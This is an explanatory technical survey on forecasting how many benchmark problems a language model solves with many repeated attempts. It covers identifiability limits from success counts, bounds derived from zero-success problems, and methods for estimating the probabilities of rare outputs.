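Some count distributions do determine the forecast. Tian and colleagues give an example with coins, each flipped twice. If a quarter of the coins land heads twice, a quarter land tails twice and half land one of each, then p, a coin's chance of heads, averages 1/2 and p² averages 1/4. The variance of p is therefore zero, so every coin is fair, and we can calculate the chance of any result in any number of further flips.

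This can happen whenever the problems have only a few levels of difficulty. *Mixtures of Experts Models* (2018) explains a counting rule due to Teicher. A distribution with G levels has 2G − 1 unknowns, namely the G success probabilities and the shares of problems at all but one level. The n attempts provide n independent frequencies, so n must be at least 2G − 1, and Teicher proved that this is enough.

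The rule assumes that the forecaster knows there are at most G levels. For two levels it requires three attempts, but with three attempts the two-level benchmark with p = 0.211 and 0.789 has the same distribution of success counts as the evenly spread benchmark. A fourth attempt distinguishes them, because the expected share of zeros is then 0.194 on the two-level benchmark and 0.2 on the evenly spread one. In general, 2G attempts are enough to distinguish a benchmark with G levels from one with any other distribution of success rates, if the frequencies of the counts are known exactly.

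No finite benchmark provides exact frequencies, and real problems rarely have just a few levels of difficulty. Singh and Singh therefore describe the limitation as generic, meaning that it applies to almost all difficulty distributions, including every one with a smooth density.

### Bounds from the share of zeros

Even without assumptions about shape, the counts limit how large or small residual failure can be. Let q be the share of problems with zero successes that a test would find if it made n attempts at each of an unlimited number of problems. Singh and Singh derive limits on residual failure at k from q alone.

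Let x = (1 − p)^n be the chance that a problem has no successes in the test. Its chance of still being unsolved after k attempts is then (1 − p)^k = x^(k/n). Since x is at most 1 and k/n is above 1, x^(k/n) can't exceed x, so residual failure can't exceed the average of x, which is q. The function x^(k/n) is also convex, so its average is at least its value at the average of x. Together, these give

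q^(k/n) ≤ residual failure at k ≤ q.

Residual failure equals q if a share q of the problems is impossible and the model always solves the rest. It equals q^(k/n) if all the problems have the same p.

In the running example, 30 of 100 problems have no successes, so the natural estimate of q is 0.30. With k/n = 100, residual failure at 10,000 attempts is between 0.30^100 (about 5 × 10⁻⁵³) and 0.30, so coverage could be anywhere from 0.70 to almost 1.

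The true q may also differ from 0.30, because 100 problems are only a sample. Singh and Singh allow for this with a Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard confidence interval for a proportion. For 30 zeros among 100 problems, the 95% interval for q runs from 0.21 to 0.40, which raises the upper limit on residual failure to 0.40 and reduces the lower limit to about 5 × 10⁻⁶⁸. The resulting interval for residual failure has at least 95% coverage whatever the difficulty distribution, provided the problems are a random sample and the attempts are independent, but it is too wide to be much use as a forecast.

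### Using all the counts

The lower bound of 5 × 10⁻⁵³ requires all 100 problems to have p = 0.012. The invented counts in the running example rule this out, because 40 of the problems have 95 successes each. Using all the counts gives much tighter bounds.

The upper bound q holds because (1 − p)^n is never below (1 − p)^k, and the counts determine the average of (1 − p)^n. Any other polynomial of degree n or less that is never below (1 − p)^k between p = 0 and p = 1 also gives an upper bound, and one that is never above it gives a lower bound. The lowest upper bound and the highest lower bound are the ends of the identified interval, which contains every value of residual failure compatible with the exact distribution of counts.

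Suppose the difficulty distribution in the running example is the fitted Beta(0.18, 0.33), so residual failure at 10,000 attempts is 0.12. With 100 attempts at each of an unlimited number of problems, the identified interval runs from about 0.087 to 0.145. This is much narrower than the bounds from q alone and would be precise enough for many purposes.

At a million attempts, the same counts are compatible with an unsolved fraction from nearly zero to about 0.145. The upper end hardly changes because the counts allow for up to 14% of the problems being impossible. The beta distribution predicts 0.05. With only 100 problems, random variation in the counts would widen both intervals considerably.

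### Four benchmarks with 10,000 attempts per problem

To see how wide the interval is in practice, Singh and Singh used public data from benchmarks where the answer was already known. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues had collected the data for *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) by making 10,000 independent attempts at each problem on several benchmarks and recording whether each attempt was correct. Much of the other research on forecasting pass@k also uses these data.

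Brown and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.6 on the mathematics problems in MATH and the easier grade-school word problems in GSM8K. They limited each answer to 512 tokens and compared the final answer with an answer key. For the programming problems in CodeContests, they allowed 1,024 tokens and ran hidden tests. With 100 attempts per problem, Llama 3 8B Instruct would have solved 82.9% of the 128 MATH problems, leaving roughly 22 unsolved. With 10,000 attempts per problem, it solved 20 of these, which corresponds to c = 0.91.

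Singh and Singh took each problem's success rate over the 10,000 attempts as its true p. From these rates they calculated the exact distribution of success counts that an unlimited number of similar problems would give with 16 or 64 attempts each. They then found the smallest and largest residual failure at 1,000 attempts that are compatible with that distribution. The table covers the 8-billion- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 Instruct.

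| Benchmark and model | Residual failure at 1,000, from the full data | Identified interval, n = 16 | Identified interval, n = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 8B | 0.0673 | 0.0009 to 0.168 | 0.0663 to 0.0683 |
| MATH, 70B | 0.0314 | 0.00003 to 0.0755 | 0.0308 to 0.0319 |
| GSM8K, 70B | 0.00214 | 0.00214 to 0.00476 | 0.00214 |
| CodeContests, 70B | 0.713 | 0.503 to 0.775 | 0.713 |

With 16 attempts per problem, the 8B model's coverage of MATH at 1,000 attempts could be anywhere from 83% to 99.9%. The largest residual failure compatible with the success counts is 183 times the smallest for this model and about 2,600 times the smallest for the 70B model. With 64 attempts per problem, the MATH intervals are only about 3% wide, and the other two intervals have practically no width. No number of extra problems with 16 attempts each could narrow the intervals this much.

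### Why some intervals are narrow

The number of problems with success probabilities between 1/k and 1/n is a poor guide to the width of the interval. At n = 64, problems in that band account for all of the residual failure on GSM8K but only 16% of it for the 8B model on MATH, yet the GSM8K interval is far narrower, with a relative width of about 10⁻⁴⁶.

The difference comes from the polynomials. To give a tight bound, a polynomial has to lie close to the curve (1 − p)^k at the problems' actual success probabilities, but it can stray elsewhere. On GSM8K, one hard problem has p = 0.0013, and all the others have p above 0.2, where (1 − p)^1,000 is practically zero. A polynomial of degree 64 can match the curve at 0.0013 and stay extremely close to zero across the easy problems. On MATH, the hard problems are scattered over many small values of p, so the polynomial has to follow the curve at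 all of them.

The easy problems also affect the interval's width. Singh and Singh built benchmarks with the same nine hard problems, one with p = 0.0002 and eight between 0.0011 and 0.015, and changed only the other 119. When the easy problems' success rates ranged from 0.2 to 0.825, the interval's width at n = 16 was about 26 times the value of its lower end. When their rates were all between 0.45 and 0.6, the width was only 0.94 times that value. At n = 64 the widths differed by a factor of more than 10¹⁶, even though residual failure at 1,000 attempts was the same on every benchmark.

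### One hard problem in 127

The single hard problem on GSM8K shows that a narrow identified interval may mean little for a real test. The 70B model solved it 13 times in 10,000 attempts. With p = 0.0013, the chance that it remains unsolved after 1,000 attempts is 0.27. Averaged over the 127 problems, this contributes 0.00214, nearly all of the benchmark's residual failure.

In a real test, this problem would most likely show zero successes. The probability that every attempt fails is 0.98 for 16 attempts and 0.92 for 64. A forecaster would then see one problem with no successes and 126 that the model solves easily. If the forecaster assumes the problem is impossible, the predicted residual failure at 1,000 attempts is 1/127, or 0.0079, almost four times the true figure. The counts from a single test with 64 attempts per problem would do little to distinguish an impossible problem from one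 the model rarely solves.

The interval is nearly a point only because the calculation assumes an unlimited number of problems. If one problem in 127 is hard, with p = 0.0013, a very large collection would include some hard problems with one success in 64 attempts and a few with two, and these successes would distinguish them from impossible problems. But a collection would need about 1,700 problems before we could expect one hard problem with a single success, and about 40,000 before we could expect one with two.

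The calculation also requires very high precision. Ordinary computer arithmetic, with about 16 digits, could not resolve any of the four cases at n = 32 or n = 64, so Singh and Singh used 120 digits. No real evaluation measures the frequencies of success counts nearly that accurately.

A beta-binomial fit does not solve this problem. Singh and Singh fitted one to the exact counts at n = 64, again for an unlimited number of problems, and it predicted a residual failure of 0.00001. For a fair comparison, they smoothed the success rates with a Jeffreys prior in both the fit and the reference. The reference value was then about 0.0021, with a 95% interval from 0.0009 to 0.0038. Even the bottom of that interval is more than 85 times the forecast. The 126 easy problems dominate the fit, and a beta distribution that matches them has almost no weight near zero.

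In coverage, this is only the difference between 99.8% and 99.999%, but it matters to anyone who needs to know how many problems will remain unsolved or how much more effort the last ones will take.

Brown and colleagues originally tested 128 GSM8K problems, and the 70B model failed all 10,000 attempts at one of them because the answer key was wrong. The gambler in the problem loses an average of $3.50 over three races, but the key gives $3. The weaker 8B model was sometimes marked correct because it made the same mistake as the key. None of the 127 problems in Singh and Singh's analysis has zero successes, so the mislabelled problem is evidently not among them. Including it as impossible would raise residual failure at 1,000 attempts from 0.0021 to 0.0099, and this one problem would account for most of the total.

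### Zeros after 10,000 attempts

Even with 10,000 attempts per problem, the 70B model never solved 87 of the 140 CodeContests problems. Singh and Singh use p = 0 for these 87 problems and get a residual failure of 0.713 at 1,000 attempts. Smoothing the success rates with the Jeffreys prior lowers this to about 0.68.

This also explains why the CodeContests interval in the table is narrow. The calculation sets p to exactly 0 for 62% of the problems before it generates any counts, and those problems account for most of the residual failure. The interval shows what 64 attempts could determine if that assumption were true, and is not evidence that the 87 problems are impossible.

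The difference between 0.713 and 0.68 is small because 1,000 attempts is well within the range of the data. Extrapolating further would bring back the difficulty seen in a test of 100 attempts. At a million attempts, the 87 problems alone would contribute 0.62 to residual failure if they are impossible, but only about 0.06 under the Jeffreys prior.

There are reasons to suspect that some problems with zero observed successes are impossible under the test conditions. Brown and colleagues used truncated sampling on CodeContests, a benchmark in which some tests reject correct programs. They ran the tests on solutions that the benchmark lists as correct, and for 35 of the 122 problems they could check, at least one of these solutions failed. Some of these problems allow several correct outputs, but their tests accept only one. A model can still pass by luck, so a faulty test does not necessarily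 make p zero.

The Pythia models are a more extreme case. None of the eight solved any CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts per problem. Brown and colleagues suggest that the models were trained on too little code. The models' success counts cannot be used to estimate how many attempts a first success would take.

### Earlier work on recovering many probabilities

Statisticians have long known how to learn about a population from a few observations of each member. In the 1960s, the psychologist Frederic Lord wanted to estimate how ability varied among people who had each answered only a few test questions. Tian and colleagues studied the same problem with a modern measure of accuracy, and their results look much more encouraging than those of Singh and Singh.

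Tian and colleagues measured error by the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance the estimated probabilities would have to move to match the true ones. If each probability is estimated separately from n trials, this error shrinks as 1/√n. They developed a method based on the first n moments whose error shrinks as 1/n, given enough members. They also proved that no method can guarantee an average error below 1/(4n), however many members there are, because different distributions can share the same first n moments.

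*Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters* (Vinayak, Kong and colleagues, 2019) showed that maximum likelihood, without assuming a shape for the distribution, achieves the same 1/n rate when n is at most about the logarithm of N, the number of members. For somewhat larger n, its error shrinks as 1/√(n log N), which is also the best possible rate. The proof requires n to be much smaller than N, so it does not cover a benchmark with 100 problems and 100 attempts at each.

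A small earth mover's distance between the estimated and true difficulty distributions does not guarantee a good forecast for many attempts. Suppose 30 of 100 problems have p = 0.001 and an estimate puts them at p = 0. The earth mover's distance is only 0.0003, well below 0.0025, the limit on guaranteed accuracy at n = 100. But with 10,000 attempts, the model would solve practically all 30, while the estimate implies that it would solve none.

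### Testing forecasts on withheld attempts

An identified interval includes the forecasts from every distribution that fits the counts, even implausible ones. In Singh and Singh's calculation for n = 16, the extreme forecasts come from distributions with only nine distinct success probabilities. Nobody would expect 128 varied mathematics problems to fall into exactly nine levels of difficulty. A forecaster who rules out such distributions can reasonably forecast a much narrower range.

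The best defence of a beta-binomial forecast is that it has predicted real results. Kazdan and colleagues tested theirs against withheld data and found it more accurate than the alternatives. Singh and Singh accept this kind of evidence but point out that it supports the model's predictions on similar data and does not show that the counts alone determine the tail.

Their own comparison gives mixed support to the beta-binomial model. With smoothed success rates and exact counts at n = 64, its forecasts of residual failure at 1,000 attempts were too high by 33% for the 8B model on MATH, 43% for the 70B model on MATH and 6% on CodeContests. These errors are modest compared with the 85-fold error on GSM8K, but they come entirely from the assumed beta shape, since the calculation removed random variation in the counts. On MATH, the counts at n = 64 determine residual failure much more closely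 than the beta fit predicts it.

Other formulas also fit some benchmarks and not others. Brown and colleagues modelled the logarithm of coverage as a·k^b, fitting the constants a and b. The formula described most of their curves well up to 10,000 attempts, but not the 8B model's results on MiniF2F-MATH, a set of formal proofs. A forecaster with a new benchmark would not know in advance whether the formula would fit.

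Withheld attempts can test a forecast only up to the number of attempts actually made. Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge that with 10,000 attempts per problem, they could not measure success rates below about 0.0001, which limited how well they could test their forecasts. They add that AI developers need forecasts for values of k several orders of magnitude higher. Good performance at 10,000 attempts is some evidence for a forecast at a million, but it does not show whether the tail continues in the same way.

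### What the theorem assumes

Singh and Singh's theorem covers pooled counts from problems drawn at random from a large population. A benchmark is often a fixed list, and the forecaster may care only about those problems. Each problem then has its own fixed p, and the exact distribution of its success count would determine that p. Singh and Singh acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to this setting.

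This exception helps little in practice with zeros. A test provides only one count per problem, and learning the distribution of counts requires repeating the test. For a problem with 100 failures, this means making more attempts, which the forecast was supposed to avoid.

The theorem also requires independent attempts and the same n for every problem. If researchers make more attempts at the problems that look hardest, the success counts no longer follow one distribution with a fixed n.

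The four benchmark calculations are case studies, and Singh and Singh make no claim about how common wide intervals are. The only interval they calculated that allows for the limited number of problems in a real test uses just the share of problems with no observed successes, not the full success counts. In simulations based on the 8B model's MATH results, with 16 attempts per problem, this interval's median upper limit for residual failure at 1,000 attempts was 0.42, compared with a true value of 0.067. An interval that used all the counts from 128 problems would probably be narrower than this but wider than the one in the table, which assumes an unlimited number of problems.

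## Measurements that say more than a zero count

A success count treats all failures alike, even when some came much closer to success than others. Suppose a model reasons about a mathematics problem whose answer is 42 and gets it wrong twice. Just before writing its final number, it gave 42 a probability of 0.3 in one attempt and one in a billion in the other.

A researcher who can read these probabilities can average them over the attempts instead of counting successes. Like the observed success rate, this average is an unbiased estimate of p, but it can be above zero even if every attempt failed. If one of 100 attempts gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 and the other 99 give it practically none, the estimate is 0.003. The estimate will usually be too low if the reasoning that leads to the right answer appears only once in a thousand attempts.

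Finer measurements like this contain more information than the number of successes, so they can overcome the limit that n attempts per problem determine only n moments of the difficulty distribution.

### The probability of a known correct answer

A researcher who already knows a correct answer can measure its probability without having the model generate it. The model processes the prompt and the answer together and gives the probability of each token of the answer, given everything before it. The probability of the whole answer is the product of these token probabilities. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula for any completion of a prompt. Because the product quickly becomes tiny, software usually adds the logarithms of the probabilities instead.

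Suppose one of the 30 zero-success problems in the running example asks for a short formula, which the model writes without reasoning first. The known answer has 12 tokens, and their natural log-probabilities add up to −9.2. The chance of writing exactly this answer is e^(−9.2), or about 0.0001. The scorer may accept other answers, so p is at least 0.0001. This bound is consistent with 100 failures in a row, but it implies at least a 63% chance of solving the problem at least once in 10,000 attempts.

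The bound also makes the choice of prior less important. The table shows the predicted chance that all 10,000 further attempts fail, with and without ruling out values of p below the bound.

| Prior | Without the bound | With p at least 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, a = 1 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Jeffreys, a = ½ | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| Beta, a = 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.048 |

The highest and lowest predictions differ by a factor of about 80 without the bound and about 13 with it.

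For long answers, the bound is usually too low to be useful, because any one text is extremely unlikely even if the model often solves the problem with other texts. A solution written by a person gives an especially weak bound, since the model may express the same idea quite differently.

The probabilities must also come from the sampling settings used in the forecast. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.2 at a temperature of 1, and its only competitor has 0.8. At a temperature of 0.6, the token's probability falls to 0.09. Truncated sampling might discard the token, which would make the bound zero.

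### Forecasting the most susceptible queries

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used output probabilities to forecast a different risk, that a harmful behaviour not seen when testing a model on a few hundred queries will appear among tens of thousands of new queries from the same source. Each query has its own probability of producing the behaviour, and most of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

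Their method converts each query's probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p and has no upper limit. Let S(ψ) be the share of queries that score above ψ. For high scores, they assume that

ln S(ψ) = aψ + b,

where a is negative. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting S(ψ) to 1/n and solving for ψ gives the score that about one query in n exceeds, which is their forecast for the highest score among n queries.

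The straight line comes from extreme-value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three families, and Jones and colleagues assume that it is the Gumbel family. A Gumbel variable exceeds x with probability 1 − e^(−ε), where ε = e^(−(x − μ)/β) and μ and β are constants. For large x, ε is small, so this probability is close to ε, whose logarithm is a straight line in x. They justify choosing the Gumbel family by analogy with the scaling laws of model training, which is suggestive but not a proof.

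On the probability scale, the line means that −ln p for the highest-risk query falls as a power of n. For example, suppose that one query in 10 has a probability above 10⁻⁸ and one in 100 above 10⁻⁶. This tenfold step shrinks the exponent from 8 to 6, a factor of 0.75. Applying the same factor at each further tenfold step gives 10^(−4.5) for one query in 1,000 and 10^(−3.4), or about 0.0004, for one in 10,000.

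Jones and colleagues tested this on four Anthropic models, using automatically written queries about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For most of these tests, they measured the probability of one fixed output, which takes a single pass through the model. They compared their forecasts with a baseline that fits a normal distribution to all the scores.

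The new method's forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual highest probability 72% of the time. Their average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for the baseline. If the 72% and 1.7 figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the error by 0.68 orders of magnitude for the new method but only 0.08 for the baseline, averaged over forecast sizes.

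The baseline was too low in 72% of forecasts, and the new method in 34%. The baseline's normal distribution has to fit the ordinary queries as well as the extreme ones, so the ordinary queries can distort its tail, much as easy problems on a benchmark distort a beta distribution's left tail. The gap was wider when Jones and colleagues forecast how often a query's probability would exceed a threshold that no test query had reached. The new method was then off by a factor of about six on average, and the baseline by a factor of more than 4,000.

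Measuring the probability of one fixed output misses every rewording of it, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku in which they sampled 100 outputs per query. Zero counts became a problem again, because a query with no successes has no usable score. The method needs only ten queries with at least one success, so where there were fewer than ten, they took 500 outputs per query. For the highest probability, the average error was 0.17 on the logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5. This error is far smaller than in the main experiment, but they had left out substances on which some query in a sample of 100 succeeded at least half the time, and many of the remaining probabilities were large enough to measure by sampling.

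These forecasts vary the query, while pass@k repeats the same one. Suppose one query in 100 has p = 0.01 and the rest have p = 0. One attempt at each of 10,000 different queries has a 63% chance of producing at least one success. But on a benchmark with the same mix of queries, 10,000 attempts at each will solve only 1% of them. The risk across new queries depends on the largest values of p, so a good fit to the upper tail is no evidence about the left-tail exponent. That exponent describes the smallest values of p, which determine whether more attempts will solve the zero-success problems.

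### Estimating probabilities too low to sample

A more direct approach is importance sampling, in which the researcher draws outputs from an altered distribution that makes successes common. The researcher then weights each output by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. Averaging these weights over all outputs, with failures counted as zero, gives an unbiased estimate of the original success probability.

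For example, suppose that the original model succeeds with probability 0.0001 and an altered version with probability 0.2, and that every successful output is 2,000 times as likely under the altered version. Out of 500 attempts with the altered version, about 100 succeed. Each success gets a weight of 1/2,000, so the estimate is (100 × 1/2,000) / 500, or 0.0001. In 500 attempts, the original model would have no successes 95% of the time.

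The altered version must be able to produce every output that counts as a success under the original. If it almost never produces the outputs that account for half of the original's success probability, most estimates will be about half the true value. The estimator stays unbiased only because one of these outputs very rarely appears and gets an enormous weight.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared importance sampling with methods that do not need to find any successes. They estimated how often a random input would lead small transformers with one, two and four layers to produce a particular token. The models always chose their most likely next token, so Wu and Hilton varied the input, as Jones and colleagues did.

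They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion random inputs for each model and type of input, and chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times. At a true probability of 10⁻⁷, direct sampling with that many runs would find at least one success less than 1% of the time.

One of the two importance sampling methods treats input positions as independent and changes each token's probability according to how much that token raises the target's score. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score only when they appear together. The first method did better on the smaller models, and the second did better on the larger ones.

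Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to numbers inside the model and estimates the probability of the rare event from that distribution's tail. The simpler of its two versions assumes that the gap between the target token's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. The better version splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, treats the parts as independent, and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n real inputs into n² artificial vectors, or about 4.3 billion if n is 65,536. The estimate is the share of these vectors that would produce the target token.

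Both importance sampling methods were more accurate than the recombination method, which was more accurate than the simpler version. The normal assumption did barely better than guessing the same probability for every target. Many of the methods often returned an estimate of exactly zero, where the error measure is undefined, so Wu and Hilton adjusted the estimates before scoring them, using a formula fitted to other targets' true probabilities. A forecaster with a new problem usually has no true probabilities to fit such a formula to.

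A theoretical example shows why activation extrapolation is still of interest. A cryptographic hash function turns any input into a string of bits that is practically unpredictable. Finding an input that gives a particular string is infeasible, so importance sampling fails. But treating the output as random immediately gives a good estimate of the string's probability.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports weaknesses in both approaches. Importance sampling often finds no inputs that produce the rarest targets, so its estimates for them are zero. The independence assumption in activation extrapolation mainly causes overestimates for rare events, because uncorrelated parts of a vector can still depend on each other. A forecaster would be wrong to treat a zero from importance sampling as evidence that a success is impossible, or a positive number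 from activation extrapolation as a lower bound.

### Tail estimates for black-box models

Both kinds of method need access to the model's internals, which outside researchers often don't have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes a method that needs only the model's responses. It estimates how often a model produces extremely long or repetitive text by splitting the rare event into a chain of more common ones.

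Suppose 10% of prompts produce responses longer than 1,000 tokens, 10% of those exceed 2,000, and 30% of those exceed 3,000. The probability of a response longer than 3,000 tokens is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.003. At each stage, the method keeps the prompts with the most extreme responses and generates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, so it always has enough examples to estimate the next step. Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations.

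The results depend on how the prompts are generated. A second language model helps turn random numbers into text, and changing that model changes the probabilities. The paper therefore describes its results as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The tested models always choose the most likely token, so repeating a prompt would give the same response.

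The method also needs a graded measure of how close a response is to the event. A benchmark that records only success or failure has no intermediate steps. For programming problems, the share of unit tests passed might work, but a program that passes nine tests out of ten may use an approach that can never pass the tenth. Dorman and colleagues also argue that rare-event methods in general need a smoothly varying substitute when successes are very sparse.

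### Rare outputs from a fixed prompt

For pass@k, the relevant methods keep the prompt fixed and estimate how often random generation produces a certain output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues use importance sampling for this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They draw responses from altered versions of a model and reweight them to estimate the original model's probability of a harmful response. Their estimates matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they could estimate probabilities of around 0.0001 from 500 samples.

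They checked their estimates against 10,000 direct samples per query but left out queries with no successes in those samples, which are the cases where a forecaster would most want the method. The comparison is also imprecise for rare responses, because 10 successes in 10,000 samples are compatible with any probability from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. One of their estimates was 5 × 10⁻¹², which is far too small to confirm with 10,000 samples.

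Finding a good altered model can be as hard as the original problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect guide would give, for any partial text, the chance that it ends in the rare event. Before the first token, that chance is the probability the researcher wants to estimate. Training a guide from ordinary samples is also slow, because if the event has probability p, only about one sample in 1/p gives a positive example.

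*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that generates text only with the original model. The method pauses many attempts at regular points and sorts the partial texts into groups. It then copies texts in groups that have few and drops some from groups that have many, adjusting the texts' weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however the groups are formed, but poorly chosen groups make it very noisy.

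In one test, a small story-writing model continued a fixed opening, and the rare event was a high score from a toxicity classifier. Direct sampling of 1,048,576 stories gave a probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵. The table compares estimates from 14,336 samples. The direct sampling row shows the expected result at that probability.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation | Runs that return zero |
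|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (expected) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 84% |
| Groups by internal state, then score | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 3% |
| Groups by score alone | 1.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 6% |
| Random groups | 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 91% |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 11% |

The best version almost always returned a positive number, but the standard deviation of its estimates was still larger than the probability being estimated. It reduced variance only about as much as doubling the number of direct samples would. Grouping by score alone rarely returned zero, but its estimates varied more than those from direct sampling would. A method can therefore replace most zeros with positive numbers without making the estimate more accurate.

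The reference value is uncertain too, because it corresponds to only 13 successes. The true probability could plausibly be from 0.7 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵, so the small differences between the average estimates are weak evidence of which method is more accurate. The best version also requires access to the model's internal state, so it can't be used with most commercial models.

### Using the extra evidence in a forecast

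In the running example, suppose the researchers know short correct answers to 10 of the 30 zero-success problems, and the model gives each answer a probability of 0.0001. The model should solve at least 6.3 of these 10 problems on average within 10,000 attempts. This raises the lower limit on forecast coverage from 0.70 to 0.76 under any prior, even if the other 20 problems are all impossible.

The probability of a known correct answer can raise the lower limit on p but cannot lower the upper limit. If that answer has a probability of 10⁻³⁰, the model may never solve the problem, or it may regularly solve it with a differently worded answer.

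The researchers could also use answer probabilities to build an informative prior. On the 70 solved problems, they can estimate how the observed success rate varies with the known answer's log-probability, then use that relationship to predict p on the other 30. The predictions would distinguish between problems with zero observed successes. But this assumes that the relationship still holds at success rates too low for the test to measure, and that known answers resemble the model's own correct answers as closely on the unsolved problems as on the solved ones.
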